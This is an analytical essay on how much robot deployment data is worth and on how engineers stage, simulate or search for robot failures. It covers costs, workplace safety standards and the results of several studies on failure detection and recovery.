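Robin's engineers got more varied data by telling robots to pick in unusual places. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that ordinary deployment rarely supplies such variety, because companies constrain the task to reach a high success rate. Its author estimates that most jobs require a success rate of 97% to 99.9%, and expects a constrained task to produce little data that would help with the next task.

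The author's most extreme example is a plug-insertion task from the robot company Sanctuary AI. If the surroundings are constrained tightly enough, engineers can cover nearly all relevant situations before deployment, so deployment adds almost nothing. The author also complains that a deployed robot never fully explores a failure mode. A robot that fumbles a bag goes on to the next order, whereas someone deliberately collecting data could present the same bag from 20 angles.

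The whole system needs a high success rate, but the policy alone can have a much lower one. In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Wulfmeier describes how Nomagic, where he is chief scientist, deploys learned models for paying customers even though the models' own success rates are well below what production requires. Conventional control software catches the models' failures. A weak policy can therefore work on real orders and fail often enough to provide data.

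*Moneyball for Physical AI*, an essay on the economics of robot data, mentions a rule of thumb that a deployment can start at 95% success, with people handling the errors, and becomes profitable at 99.5%. Failures are ten times as frequent at 95% as at 99.5%, so the company collects them fastest while it is losing money.

There is less reason to doubt that companies constrain their robots' tasks. Li and colleagues describe the practice in industry. *Moneyball for Physical AI* attributes to Kyle Vedder, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, the related argument that the businesses willing to pay for early robots tend to be those whose work varies little.

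What a constrained task can still teach is harder to settle. *Moneyball for Physical AI* compares a deployment to an oil well whose output falls steeply, and gives a formula for the value of n records from one site:

U(n) = U₀ + ΔU(1 − e^(−n/n_c))

Here U₀ is the starting value, ΔU is the most the site can add, and n_c sets how quickly its gains shrink. The site has supplied 63% of that maximum after n_c records and 95% after 3n_c. The evidence for diminishing returns comes mostly from language models. For example, they learn almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from new text, but the returns have fallen sharply by the sixteenth pass.

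The formula suits a site with a limited number of equally common situations. If some situations are far rarer than others, new ones keep turning up, though more and more slowly, as they did for the robot with 1,000 failure modes of unequal frequency. The essay describes real-world events as heavy-tailed, and that description fits this slower decline better than it fits the essay's formula.

Repeated experience of one fixed task can also be valuable. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training on data from 96 robots raised the success rate for packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The policy started well below the 97% that the sceptical author considers useful, so the result does not show how much the same data would add to a policy already good enough to deploy. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also had more data, because each robot collected data for the same length of time.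 Their advantage could have come from the quantity of data, the differences between robots, or both.

### The case for learning in deployment

Wulfmeier argues that long-tail cases appear only in production, because nobody can predict them all in advance. On this view, the final gains needed to exceed a 99.9% success rate have to come from deployment. Nomagic says it has collected millions of real-world edge cases in what it calls a "Library of Chaos". The company sells warehouse robots and owns this data, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Its published evidence on manipulation is still slight and comes mainly from a VLA that handles selected edge cases at one customer's site.

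Wulfmeier mainly discusses mastering a particular job, while *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* is more about a model's general abilities. The two positions are partly compatible, since records of one warehouse's awkward packages could be the best possible data for that warehouse and of little use in a kitchen. They differ on how useful such data is for tasks between those two extremes. Wulfmeier expects experience to carry over to similar tasks and new hardware, and Nomagic plans to test this with a gripper for shoeboxes.

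Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, defends deployment on the broader ground that collecting real-world data is easier than inventing technology to avoid needing it (*Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Automated podcast interview, 2026). But he thinks some deployments are more useful than others. A model may learn little from very repetitive tasks after the first few hours. In his view, the best jobs are ones that a robot can do decently but where it still occasionally fails in ways nobody predicted.

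In one of Levine's examples, a kitchen-cleaning robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, then picked it up and put it away instead of washing it again. A team planning data collection might think of a dropped plate, but not of every decision that follows. Failures lead robots into situations that successful episodes never contain, which is a good reason to expect some useful variety even from a familiar task.

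McCormick and Beard propose widening the operating limits in small steps. Beard is chief executive of Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, had more than 300 robots at customers' sites by January 2026, and would sell robots at every stage of the plan. At each step, customers would pay for robots to do slightly more varied work, and the company would use the resulting data, especially from human interventions, to prepare for the next step. If the plan works, the limits that narrow a fleet's records will gradually loosen.

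Pooling data from many narrow jobs might also help. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* accepts that thousands more recordings of the same bottle cap may add little for a robot that already opens it reliably. The company argues that those recordings could still help a general model that also learns from many other jobs. Skild has more than 60 paying customers and stands to gain if this is true, but it gives no measurements of the effect.

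Levine describes indirect evidence for pooling data. Before founding Physical Intelligence, he and his colleagues asked 33 other laboratories for robot data and trained one model on all of it. Some of the laboratories then compared the model with their own systems, and its success rate was on average 50% better. The tasks were simple academic ones, and the data did not come from commercial deployment. The result supports the idea that data from different places can be more useful when combined, but it provides little evidence about the value of failures.

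### Homes and changing sites

Homes are the main exception to the sceptical argument. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* names Weave and 1X, two companies that can have a person take over a home robot remotely when it gets stuck, but calls such interventions an excruciating way to collect the right data. The fleets have also been small. In Automated's interview, the host recalls that Weave, when it had 15 employees, said it had deployed more robots than that.

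Wulfmeier expects robots to mature in warehouses and factories long before they do in homes. Warehouses already produce data, and engineers can test new models there while the older software catches mistakes. Homes offer better coverage but give companies fewer ways to make an unreliable policy useful, so the most informative places may be among the last to have many robots.

Even a narrow site can become more varied over time. Skild AI reports that suppliers change components, factories rearrange workstations and customers alter the order of assembly. According to *Moneyball for Physical AI*, a continuing deployment keeps producing data of lasting value only if conditions change in this way. Robin's results are consistent with this. The model trained on recent data predicted the outcomes of centre picks better than the one trained on older data, although the recent dataset was also larger.

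### How to measure the value of deployment data

An experiment could separate these views by holding the number of recordings constant. Engineers would train one copy of a policy on 10,000 episodes from a single site, a second copy on 10,000 episodes from 50 sites, and a third on as many staged episodes as the same money could buy. They would then test all three at the single site and at sites that had supplied no data.

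If the policy trained at one site matched the others everywhere, narrow data would be far more useful than the sceptics think. If it did best at its own site and poorly elsewhere, the result would support both Wulfmeier's view of mastery and the sceptics' view of general ability. The policy trained on staged data might also do best both at that site and elsewhere, in which case companies would do better to hire people to invent difficult situations. Robin's engineers ran a small version of this experiment when they replaced a tenth of their training data, but they tested only predictions of success, at sites already in use. The full test would take a long time for reliable policies. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate would require about 2,300 trials of each policy at each kind of site, or nearly 40 hours at one trial a minute.

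A company could get some indication sooner of whether more failures from a site would add coverage by applying Good-Turing estimation to the site's existing logs. This estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. More failures would add little coverage if that chance fell towards zero while the robot kept failing, but would still add some if it stayed high.

*Moneyball for Physical AI* suggests other measures. One is to group recordings by the similarity of their tasks, objects and surroundings, and track how many groups a fleet has covered. Another is to look for moments when several models disagree, a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Both measures would miss a worn suction cup that looks new on camera, and both might register new wallpaper even though it doesn't require the robot to learn anything.

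The essay's other proposed measure, the engineering cost of each additional task, is harder to distort in this way. If experience from earlier deployments carries over, a company's tenth task should take less new data and labour than its second. Skild AI's argument depends on this saving. The company publishes its revenue and number of customers, but not how its engineering cost per additional task has changed.

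## Causing failures on purpose on physical robots

Engineers who already know that worn suction cups drop bags can fit a worn cup instead of waiting 50,000 lifts for the next drop. There are four main ways to collect extra failures on physical robots. A person can act out a failure by remote control, disturb the scene or the robot while the policy runs, or put the robot in a bad state and record the recovery. A laboratory can also keep the failures that occur when it tests its policies. Only some of these recordings resemble the failures of a good policy in deployment.

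### Failures that a person acts out

An operator who drops bags on purpose can choose the bag, the height and the moment, and can produce kinds of failure that a policy would take years to show. But a policy usually fails gradually, through a series of slightly worse commands, whereas an operator is likely to lift the bag competently and then cut the suction. So the seconds before the drop, which matter most for learning to avoid it, may be unrealistic even if the fall looks real.

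The BotFails dataset, from *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), shows people steering a small arm through ten tasks, such as making coffee and sorting screws. It includes failures, such as a spilled cup, and harmless oddities, such as someone walking past in the background. The researchers also recorded a learned policy doing one task, soldering. They couldn't control what went wrong in these recordings, so they got fewer kinds of failure, but they consider the recordings closer to real use.

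They used both sets to test anomaly detectors, which learn from successful demonstrations and then score how unusual each new moment looks. Their detector had an AUC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on the soldering policy. An autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs poorly, had an AUC of 0.499 on BotFails, no better than guessing, but 0.811 on the soldering policy.

Soldering may be an easier task to monitor, so the higher scores don't prove that staging caused the difference. But the ranking of the detectors also changed. The autoencoder came last of four on the staged recordings, so a team that chose a detector from staged failures alone would have rejected it. On the real policy, it beat one of the other detectors and came within two percentage points of another that had been far ahead of it.

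Rolland and colleagues could not test a fifth detector on BotFails because it needs a policy's successive plans, which a person steering a robot does not produce. The detector compares these plans and raises an alarm when the overlapping parts disagree. It did poorly on the soldering policy (0.536), but acted failures would be equally unusable for testing any other method that relies on a policy's own predictions.

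People also fail by accident while giving demonstrations. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMIND*, released 107,000 successful recordings and 5,000 failed ones, with notes on the causes. In one failure, the gripper opened early and dropped a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by mistake. In another, a plate slipped out of a rack, probably because the operator got in the way or the camera's view was blocked. The researchers had operators rest in turns because tired people make more errors.

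Recordings like these could teach a failure detector what a dropped carrot looks like, but they contain little evidence about why a good policy would drop one, since a policy doesn't get tired or press a button by accident.

### Disturbing the robot while it works

If someone nudges a bag while the policy is lifting it, everything the robot does next still comes from the policy. How closely the failure resembles a natural one depends on the disturbance. Fitting a worn suction cup reproduces a real cause of failure, but pushing the bag by hand may make it swing in a way that never occurs in the warehouse.

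A good policy will also survive many disturbances. These near misses may be useful, but engineers who want a failure have to try again.

*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison on real robots, although its disturbances happened while a person was steering. The researchers, from AgiBot, trained policies on three sets with equal numbers of recordings. The first set contained ordinary demonstrations. In the second, another person moved or rotated objects while the operator worked. The third consisted mostly of human corrections made when the policy failed. The scores below are the average share of a task's steps that each final policy completed over 50 trials.

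| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations with disturbances | Corrections of the policy's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a sandwich | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Inserting a connector | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Heating food in a microwave | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Typing on a small keyboard | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Disturbances worked almost as well as corrections for the connector task but were useless for typing. This is plausibly because moving a connector creates the same misalignment that makes a policy miss the socket, while moving a keyboard doesn't show the policy which key comes next. Wang and colleagues argue that failures caused on purpose cover only part of what goes wrong in deployment, and that the important failures change as a policy improves.

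The researchers were testing their own method, and the comparison favours it in one respect. They fine-tuned the winning policies only on the segments in which a person took over, so the training data was concentrated on the difficult moments. Some of the advantage may come from that focus rather than from the failures being natural.

More importantly, these policies failed often. The connector policy scored zero after its first 20 demonstrations, so it needed correcting almost every time it ran. The method that did best in this comparison depends on failures, which become scarce as the policy improves, whereas a person can keep moving connectors indefinitely.

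The two approaches can be combined. AgiBot's system can rewind the robot by up to three seconds after a failure, and the operator may then disturb the scene before demonstrating a correction. One natural failure could therefore yield several different recordings, although the experiments don't separately measure how much the disturbances help.

### Starting from a bad state

Recovery data depends even less on the policy, since only the starting state needs to resemble a real failure. In *χ₀*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) collected such data for robots that fold and hang clothes.

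They compared it with DAgger, in which the operator took over once the policy had missed the garment more than ten times in a row or repeated the same movements for more than ten steps without progress. In their shortcut, "heuristic DAgger", the recording begins with the robot already in trouble, for example with a misaligned grasp or a half-dropped garment, so the policy doesn't have to run.

The paper gives two accounts of where these starting states come from. The main text says the researchers designed them by hand, while the appendix describes them as the states in which operators had interrupted a failing policy. Only states copied from interrupted runs are certain to be ones the policy reaches. If the appendix is right, the shortcut still needs some natural failures, but people can reuse each one many times.

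Both methods raised the success rate at folding T-shirts and hanging shirts, and Yu and colleagues judge the quality of recovery comparable. With the stronger of two base models, waiting for real failures led to more completed tasks per hour and fewer retries. Each result comes from 30 trials, too few to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points in success. Still, setting up bad states on purpose appears worthwhile for clothes, provided that someone knows which ones to set up.

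Some failures have no bad state that a person could lay out on a table. One of the two common failures that remained in this project was stagnation, in which the robot repeats a useless movement. The shirt may look ordinary at that moment. The fault is in the policy's response to the shirt, and running the policy is the only way to find it.

### Failures left over from tests

Testing a policy produces failures without anyone acting them out or interfering with the robot. Selvaraj and colleagues released 3,118 episodes from such tests of seven policies, in a benchmark called ArmnetBench. The failures are genuine, but they come mostly from weak policies, which learned each task from only 50 demonstrations. All 270 attempts to clip a cable in place failed, and half the attempts failed even on the easiest task.

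A weak policy fails for common reasons, so its failure data can contain few rare failures. When the bag robot was new, a collection of 2,288 failures, the number in the ArmnetBench release, would have included only about 28 from its 500 rarest modes. After engineers removed the four most common modes, a collection of the same size would include about 1,144 from those 500 modes.

Weak policies also tend to fail early. If an arm never gets the cable into the clip, its recordings can't include the cable springing back out. A stronger policy might have that problem often.

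One could test how much this matters by training a failure detector with one policy's episodes held out, as Selvaraj and colleagues suggest. If a detector trained on the six weaker policies recognised the failures of the strongest, weak policies could stand in for strong ones, at least for training failure detectors.

The researchers cut each successful recording in the release at the moment of completion, but let each failure run until the operator stopped it. Failures therefore tend to last longer and end with the arm moving idly. A network could learn to tell the two apart from length alone and score well on the dataset, yet be useless on a working robot, where it has to detect a failure before the episode ends. Anyone using the release can reduce this problem by trimming all the recordings to similar lengths.

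The same habit affects reinforcement learning. The last frame of a failed recording marks when the operator gave up, which may be long after the task became hopeless, or before the policy would have recovered. The camera images also contain a subtler clue to the outcome. On some of the arms, a misaligned or blurry camera affected every policy but one, so a network might recognise the policy from the images and guess the outcome from how often that policy succeeds.

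### What a failure costs

An operator has to set up each attempt, watch it, label it and reset the scene. Each attempt wears the motors, cables and grippers a little, and some attempts break them. Attempts may also spoil the goods. If the robot comes from a working line, the company also loses whatever the robot would have produced.

Amazon's experience shows that some failures do almost no harm. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that use several suction cups to lift products out of a container. About one pick in 12 failed in the main dataset. If the product stays in the container undamaged, the robot can simply try again. If it falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it, and it may obstruct other robots. If the robot lifts two products at once, the error causes more problems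 later in the warehouse. A damaged product has to be taken out and replaced. The engineers say such failures can be very expensive.

They also collected about 13,000 picks that the software chose at random, many involving partly hidden products. About 18.5% of these picks failed, more than twice the usual rate. Random placement similarly raised the number of failures for Amazon's package robots. Adding the training portion of the random picks to the new model's training data raised its AUC on other randomly chosen picks from 0.859 to 0.881.

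A better-scoring model doesn't reduce every kind of failure equally. After a week's trial with about 17,000 picks, Wang and colleagues estimated that their new model could cut "mispicks" by 38% but double picks by only 2%. The training labels recorded only success or failure, so training didn't penalize the expensive kinds of failure more than the others.

### A budget for 1,000 failures

Suppose a company wants 20 recordings of each of 50 failure modes that are safe to stage. All figures in the middle column below are assumptions, and amounts of money are in US dollars.

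| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | An engineer needs two hours per mode to find a way of causing it, at $50 an hour | $5,000 |
| Operators | Half the attempts produce the intended failure; each attempt takes three minutes with its reset; two people work at $50 an hour each | $10,000 |
| Robot | It costs $10 an hour, for 100 hours of preparation and 100 hours of attempts | $2,000 |
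| Wear and breakage | One repair in every 200 failures, at $500 | $2,500 |
| Spoiled goods | $3 per failure | $3,000 |
| Lost production | The robot would otherwise have earned $30 an hour | $6,000 |
| Total | | $28,500 |

The three minutes cover an episode of about 30 seconds, slightly longer than the ArmnetBench average of 25, plus resetting and labelling.

These staged failures are cheap, at $28.50 each. If each mode occurred naturally once in a million lifts, a fleet of 100 robots working nonstop at one lift a minute would need more than four months to record 20 examples of each, and a single robot would need 38 years. The premise that staging costs too much is therefore weak for ordinary failures of known kinds.

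The total depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If only one attempt in 20 produced the intended failure, as might happen with a policy that survives most disturbances, the total would rise to about $155,000. A single expensive mode could also account for most of the total. If the hour's stoppage after a cooking oil spill cost $5,000 (another assumption), 20 recordings of that mode alone would cost $100,000.

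The budget also depends on already having a list of 50 modes. After the bag robot's first 100 drops, engineers had seen about 69 modes and could stage those as often as they liked, but they would have had to guess what the other 456 were before staging them. For a long-tailed distribution, that is a more serious obstacle than the money.

### Forces, flying objects and people

Deliberately caused failures need a limit on the risk of injury that is separate from the budget, because a company can't weigh an injury against the value of a recording the way it can weigh the price of a burst bag.

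The danger extends beyond the arm's reach. A bottle that drops from the suction cup 1.5 metres up, while the arm is swinging at two metres a second, lands more than a metre away, and broken glass travels further. A gripper that closes on the wrong thing can crush it, and an arm that pushes against a jammed part can release it suddenly. People also come close to the robot hundreds of times a day to reset the scene.

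Official records describe how older robots have hurt people. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the federal register of workplace deaths. In nearly four-fifths of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. Finger amputations and fractures were common.

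These numbers can't be used to calculate an injury rate for learned policies. They leave out minor injuries and the hours that people spent near robots, and they come mostly from a period when conventional programs controlled nearly all industrial machines. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, testing, setup, adjustment or maintenance. That pattern probably holds for learned policies too, and staging failures is this kind of work.

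ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the surroundings. The company that assembles the installation must identify the hazards and reduce the risks. Functions that protect people, such as emergency stops and speed limits, must meet set levels of reliability. If people work within reach of a moving robot, it must either keep a safe distance from them or limit the force and pressure of any contact. When someone controls the robot by hand from inside the guarded area, the arm normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while that person holds down an enabling switch.

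Much of this applies unchanged to a learned policy. A light barrier that cuts power to the motors works whether a neural network or a hand-written program issued the last command. Identifying the hazards is harder, because an engineer can list every movement of a conventional welding robot but not everything a policy might do when a customer gives it a new instruction. Limiting the arm's force also doesn't make it safe for the robot to hold a kitchen knife. The standard doesn't cover home robots.

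Safety rules can also change the failure that engineers are trying to record. If a bag comes loose only during a fast swing, an arm limited to 250 millimetres a second may never drop it. The team could run the arm at full speed behind a fence, but then the recording would not include people, whose movements might confuse the policy in real use.

Some failures, such as crushing a person's hand or pouring boiling water beside a child, are too dangerous to stage for training data. Engineers could use a dummy hand with force sensors to measure how hard the gripper squeezes, which would help them set a force limit. But the dummy wouldn't show how a person reacts, pulls away or gets caught. A simulator can show more of this without hurting anybody, to the extent that its physics and simulated people are realistic.

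### Watching for something that seldom happens

Supervision becomes harder as failures become rarer. A person watching a robot that fails every few minutes has a reason to stay alert, but if the robot works for days without trouble, their attention drifts and they may react late or do the wrong thing. Safety drivers in test cars on public roads face the same problem, and they may have only a second or two to respond.

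As a result, a better policy can be more dangerous to test than a worse one. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous movement in one of every 20 episodes, and an alert supervisor fails to stop 1% of them. That makes five uncontrolled movements in 10,000 episodes. Engineers then improve the policy so that it makes a dangerous movement only once in 200 episodes, but the supervisor, who now expects nothing to happen, misses 20% of them. The total doubles to ten. If the policy made only one dangerous movement in 20,000 episodes, a supervisor who missed half of them would let through just one in 40,000 episodes. These rates are invented, but they show why a company shouldn't relax supervision just because a policy has started to improve.

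Staging a failure has a safety advantage because everyone knows that it is coming and can stand back with a hand on the stop button. Waiting for natural failures demands far more vigilance. But a crew watching for the staged failure, such as a dropped bag, may be slow to notice a different one, such as the arm swinging towards a colleague.

Data collectors also save money by having each person watch more robots. One operator supervised all three ArmnetBench setups. In AgiBot's experiments, one person supervised two sandwich-making robots while a model checked whether each step was complete. If a step took too long, the robot stopped and waited for help. With a policy that succeeded 40% of the time, waiting took up about 7% of the recorded frames. Using a time limit works well when a robot is stuck with a slice of bread, but not when a bottle falls, because it reaches the floor long before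 the limit expires.

### Cheap arms and soft objects

The danger and expense may be exaggerated, since many failures can be produced without an industrial robot. ArmnetBench used small, inexpensive arms, and a single operator oversaw more than 2,000 failures. Some failures, such as a shirt falling off a hanger, do no damage. With light arms, soft objects and strict force limits, a laboratory can let its policies fail repeatedly at little risk or expense.

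Using a cheap arm works well for many kinds of failure. A policy that misjudges where an object is, picks the wrong one, skips a step or repeats a useless movement may behave much the same on a cheap arm as on an expensive one. The recordings may need adapting to the expensive robot, but collecting them doesn't require breaking anything.

The approach leaves out failures that depend on weight, speed, force or the particular hardware. For example, a small arm with a two-fingered gripper has no suction cup to wear out, and a foam block doesn't shatter, leak or cut anyone. A force limit can also make an arm that would have crushed a box stop against it instead, so the recording shows a stuck robot.

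The missing failures include some of the most expensive ones. For example, a warehouse could record many slipped grips on padded dummy items without ever recording a suction gripper pulling the cap off a full bottle of oil.

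## Simulated failures and methods that need no failures

Simulation removes the danger of causing failures and most of the wait for them. A simulated bottle can lose its cap repeatedly without stopping a production line, and 1,000 simulated robots that each complete one episode a minute finish a million episodes in under 17 hours. One real robot at one episode a minute would need nearly two years. How engineers create the simulated failures determines whether a policy can learn from them and whether they cover what the real robot will encounter.

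### Spoiling a successful episode

The simplest method is to alter a successful episode so that it fails. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts with successful scripted episodes of 52 tasks in RLBench, a simulator for robot arms. Its program divides an episode into steps, picks one at random and changes it so that the gripper stays open, closes in slightly the wrong place, handles the wrong object, or leaves the right object in the wrong place or state. The simulator then runs the altered episode.

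The engineers know which step they altered, so every failure comes with a correct label for its cause. Recordings from deployment usually lack such labels.

Nobody can replay a real recording with different commands, so the researchers kept the robot's movements and changed either the instruction or the final image. In some examples they rewrote the instruction, so that a robot that had correctly put a carrot in a pot seemed to have failed to follow an instruction to put it in the sink. In others they replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. The images are real, but none of them show a robot slipping, colliding or dropping anything.

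The researchers trained a vision-language model called Guardian on more than 36,000 examples, including faulty written plans. Guardian judges each step from images taken before and after it. The base model's accuracy averaged 71% across three sets of real-world tests. Training on the simulated examples alone did not improve this average (69%), and training on the altered real recordings alone barely did (72%), but training on both raised it to 82%. The combined set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

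*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Dream2Fix, a method that spoils real recordings more thoroughly. The software finds when the gripper opens or closes and alters the commands around that moment. It can delay or weaken the closing, keep the gripper open, or shift the arm sideways. A world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions as video, then generates what might have happened under the altered commands.

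The correction follows from the disturbance. If the software moved the arm two steps too far right, the correct action is labeled as two steps left. Ordinary failure recordings are hard to learn from because they lack this correction, which Dream2Fix supplies.

World models can generate nonsense, so each clip has to pass four checks:

- A vision-language model compares the clip with the original success and judges whether the task failed and whether the picture is badly distorted.
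- A network estimates from pairs of frames how far the arm moved, and the software compares this with the movement that the world model was supposed to show.
- Another network estimates the joint angles, and the software rejects impossible positions and sudden accelerations.
- A tracking program follows a grid of 100 points through the clip to catch flickering and warping.

The checks rejected 41.9% of the clips and left more than 120,000 pairs of failures and corrections. Even in the generated failures that the researchers compared with real recordings, the mismatch between visible and intended arm movement was about twice as large as in the recordings.

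None of these checks establishes whether the object would really have slipped from a weak grip. The world model determines whether it slips in the clip, and the vision-language model discards clips in which the task succeeds. If the world model makes objects slip too easily, the error can pass all four checks.

A vision-language model trained on these pairs scored 81.3% for correction accuracy on generated clips but only 47.2% on 100 recordings from a real arm. Its score for telling success from failure on the real recordings also fell, from 93% to 82%. That comparison may be misleading, because a model that always reported failure would score well if most of the recordings were failures.

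The researchers then had a robot carry out the suggested corrections. It recovered from 46% of failures in one set of 50 trials and 40% in another. With corrections from Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model without this training, it recovered from 36% and 30%. Each difference is five trials and could be due to chance.

### Moving a recorded failure into a new scene

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from real failures instead. A two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. In 35 of the 80 recordings, the gripper missed the reel, let it slip during pickup, or dropped it during the handover.

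Each simulated failure takes its movement from a failed recording, called the donor, and its scene from a successful one, called the host. The software applies the donor's movement around the failure to the host robot, starting from where the host's arms are at the same step of the task. A world model fine-tuned on both successes and failures then generates 3.2 seconds of video. In one example, the donor robot drops a reel outside a bin, and the generated video shows a different, blue reel falling onto the host's table.

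The same movement can have a different result in a new scene, so a labelling program and human reviewers judge what each video shows. The researchers paired each of 27 donors with two hosts and generated two videos per pair, making 108 candidates. Of these, 75 videos, from 23 donors, showed usable failures. The robot failed in the intended way in 69 of them and in another of the three known ways in the other six.

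The researchers tested the clips by training failure detectors on the same 66 real recordings, with and without the clips added. The table reports average precision, which summarises the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. A perfect detector would score 1.

| Training data | Failures detected | Clean episodes with a false alarm | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, one normal moment per failure moment | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 | 0.31 |
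| Real recordings, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 | 0.41 |
| Real recordings plus 75 generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 | 0.51 |

The best detector caught five more failures than its rival and raised five fewer false alarms, which is promising, but the test was preliminary. Changing the ratio of normal to failed moments added seven detections without any generated clips, so further tuning might have closed the gap. The number of failures is also small. Suppose the best detector caught everything its rival did plus five more, so that they disagreed on only five failures. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same detector about 6% of the time.

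The test provides little evidence about unfamiliar failures, because all 36 failures in it were of the three kinds in the training data. During the test session, the robot also dropped one reel while carrying it, which was a fourth kind of failure, but the researchers excluded that recording.

FailureGen could still help with a failure mode that has appeared only a few times. Each successful donor yielded about three clips. If a repair needs 20 recordings and the generated ones are as useful as real ones, five real failures would be enough. For a mode that occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the average wait would fall from two million episodes to 500,000. But FailureGen needs at least one real failure of a mode to generate recordings of it.

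### A world model's bias towards success

World models learn from recordings, and most robot recordings show successes, so a world model given a risky action may generate a video in which everything goes well. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) found in *STRESSDREAM* that randomly generated videos were often too optimistic, even after they fine-tuned a world model on about 150 successes and failures per task. When they randomly generated videos from the starting images and actions of 100 real recordings that ended in failure, the videos showed only 54% of the failures.

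Part of the problem is that random sampling can miss rare failures. If the world model gives a spill a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of ten random videos will show it. StressDream instead searches for the bad outcome.

This kind of world model starts from random noise and turns it into video in steps. For given starting images and actions, the noise alone determines the video, so the researchers can change the outcome by changing the noise. They give a vision-language model the video and a sentence such as "the coffee beans spill", and calculate

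C = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. The computer adjusts the noise in the direction that increases C, generates a new video and repeats this ten times.

Unless the search is restricted, it can produce noise unlike anything in training, and the resulting video may show an impossible spill. The noise for the robot videos consists of 57,600 numbers. If these are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the square root of the sum of their squares is almost always close to √57,600, or 240. StressDream penalises noise when this value is far from 240 and when the noise contains regular patterns.

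This steering raised the share of failures revealed from 54% to 94%. That figure doesn't measure how often steering would make a safe action appear to fail, but some demonstrations are reassuring. Steering made beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, and didn't make sticky sweets fall out of an open bag.

Seo and colleagues also used the method to improve a policy. They took 40 successful demonstrations per task and gave full weight to those that still succeeded in the steered videos. Those that failed in the videos were in effect near misses, and they got a tenth of the weight so that the policy would copy them less. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

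StressDream still needs someone to describe the bad outcome, and its world model must have learned that the outcome is possible. A driving model that had not trained on collisions could not generate a crash when the researchers tried to steer it towards one. They warn that StressDream may miss any outcome absent from the world model's training data. Steering can correct a model that underestimates a known failure, but the model still needs recordings of failures to learn about them.

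### Searching for conditions that break a policy

Another approach is to look for the conditions in which a particular policy fails. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) first run the policy under variations they chose, such as different table colours, object shapes and light levels, and label each run as a success or failure. A network converts each run into 512 numbers, which locate it in a space where runs with the same outcome lie close together. A second program then learns to move through this space towards failures.

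The program assumes that any point it reaches has the same outcome as the nearest labelled run, so it can search without using the robot again. The researchers claim that RoboMD finds up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than vision-language models. In an earlier version of the paper, RoboMD's accuracy on unseen variations ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

The reward for finding a failure shrinks with distance from the labelled runs, which keeps the search in conditions where its predictions are more reliable. The search might predict failures with an untested table colour, but if every labelled run used a new suction cup, nothing in the data would point to failures with a worn one.

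In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) ran the policy in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular robot's workspace. Taking 100 photographs and reconstructing the scene from them with Gaussian splatting took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy about 500 times per task while moving objects by up to five centimetres, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and disturbing the robot's actions. About 40% of the runs failed, without any risk to the robot.

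From these runs, a network learned a safety value Q for each action. At every moment, another score, h, measures whether the robot can see, recognise and grasp the object. The safety value then follows the rule

Q(now) = min(h(now), γQ(next))

where γ is a discount factor for later moments. Because the rule takes the smaller value, one bad moment lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to it. If Q falls below zero, the software adjusts the next action in the direction that raises Q.

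In 50 trials of each of two tasks on a real robot, the reported success rate was 20% to 25% without the system and 100% with it. Some of these figures need correcting, because 25% of 50 trials is 12.5 successes. Even 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

The result applies to objects displaced by up to five centimetres and rotated by up to 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum found the safety value unreliable beyond those limits. With the twin, they could explore a small region densely, but they had to choose that region themselves.

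### How well simulated contact matches reality

Ahmed and Begum's digital twin reproduces the scene's appearance and the robot's geometry, but not contact forces. It had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

An error of that size may be acceptable at first. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes, and a simulator reproduces 92% of those failures. If engineers fix all the failures they can reproduce, the real failure rate falls to 0.08%. But the simulator now shows no failures, so it cannot help with the rest. The share of failures a simulator misses could also be larger for a good policy than for Ahmed and Begum's, which often failed simply because the arm went to the wrong place.

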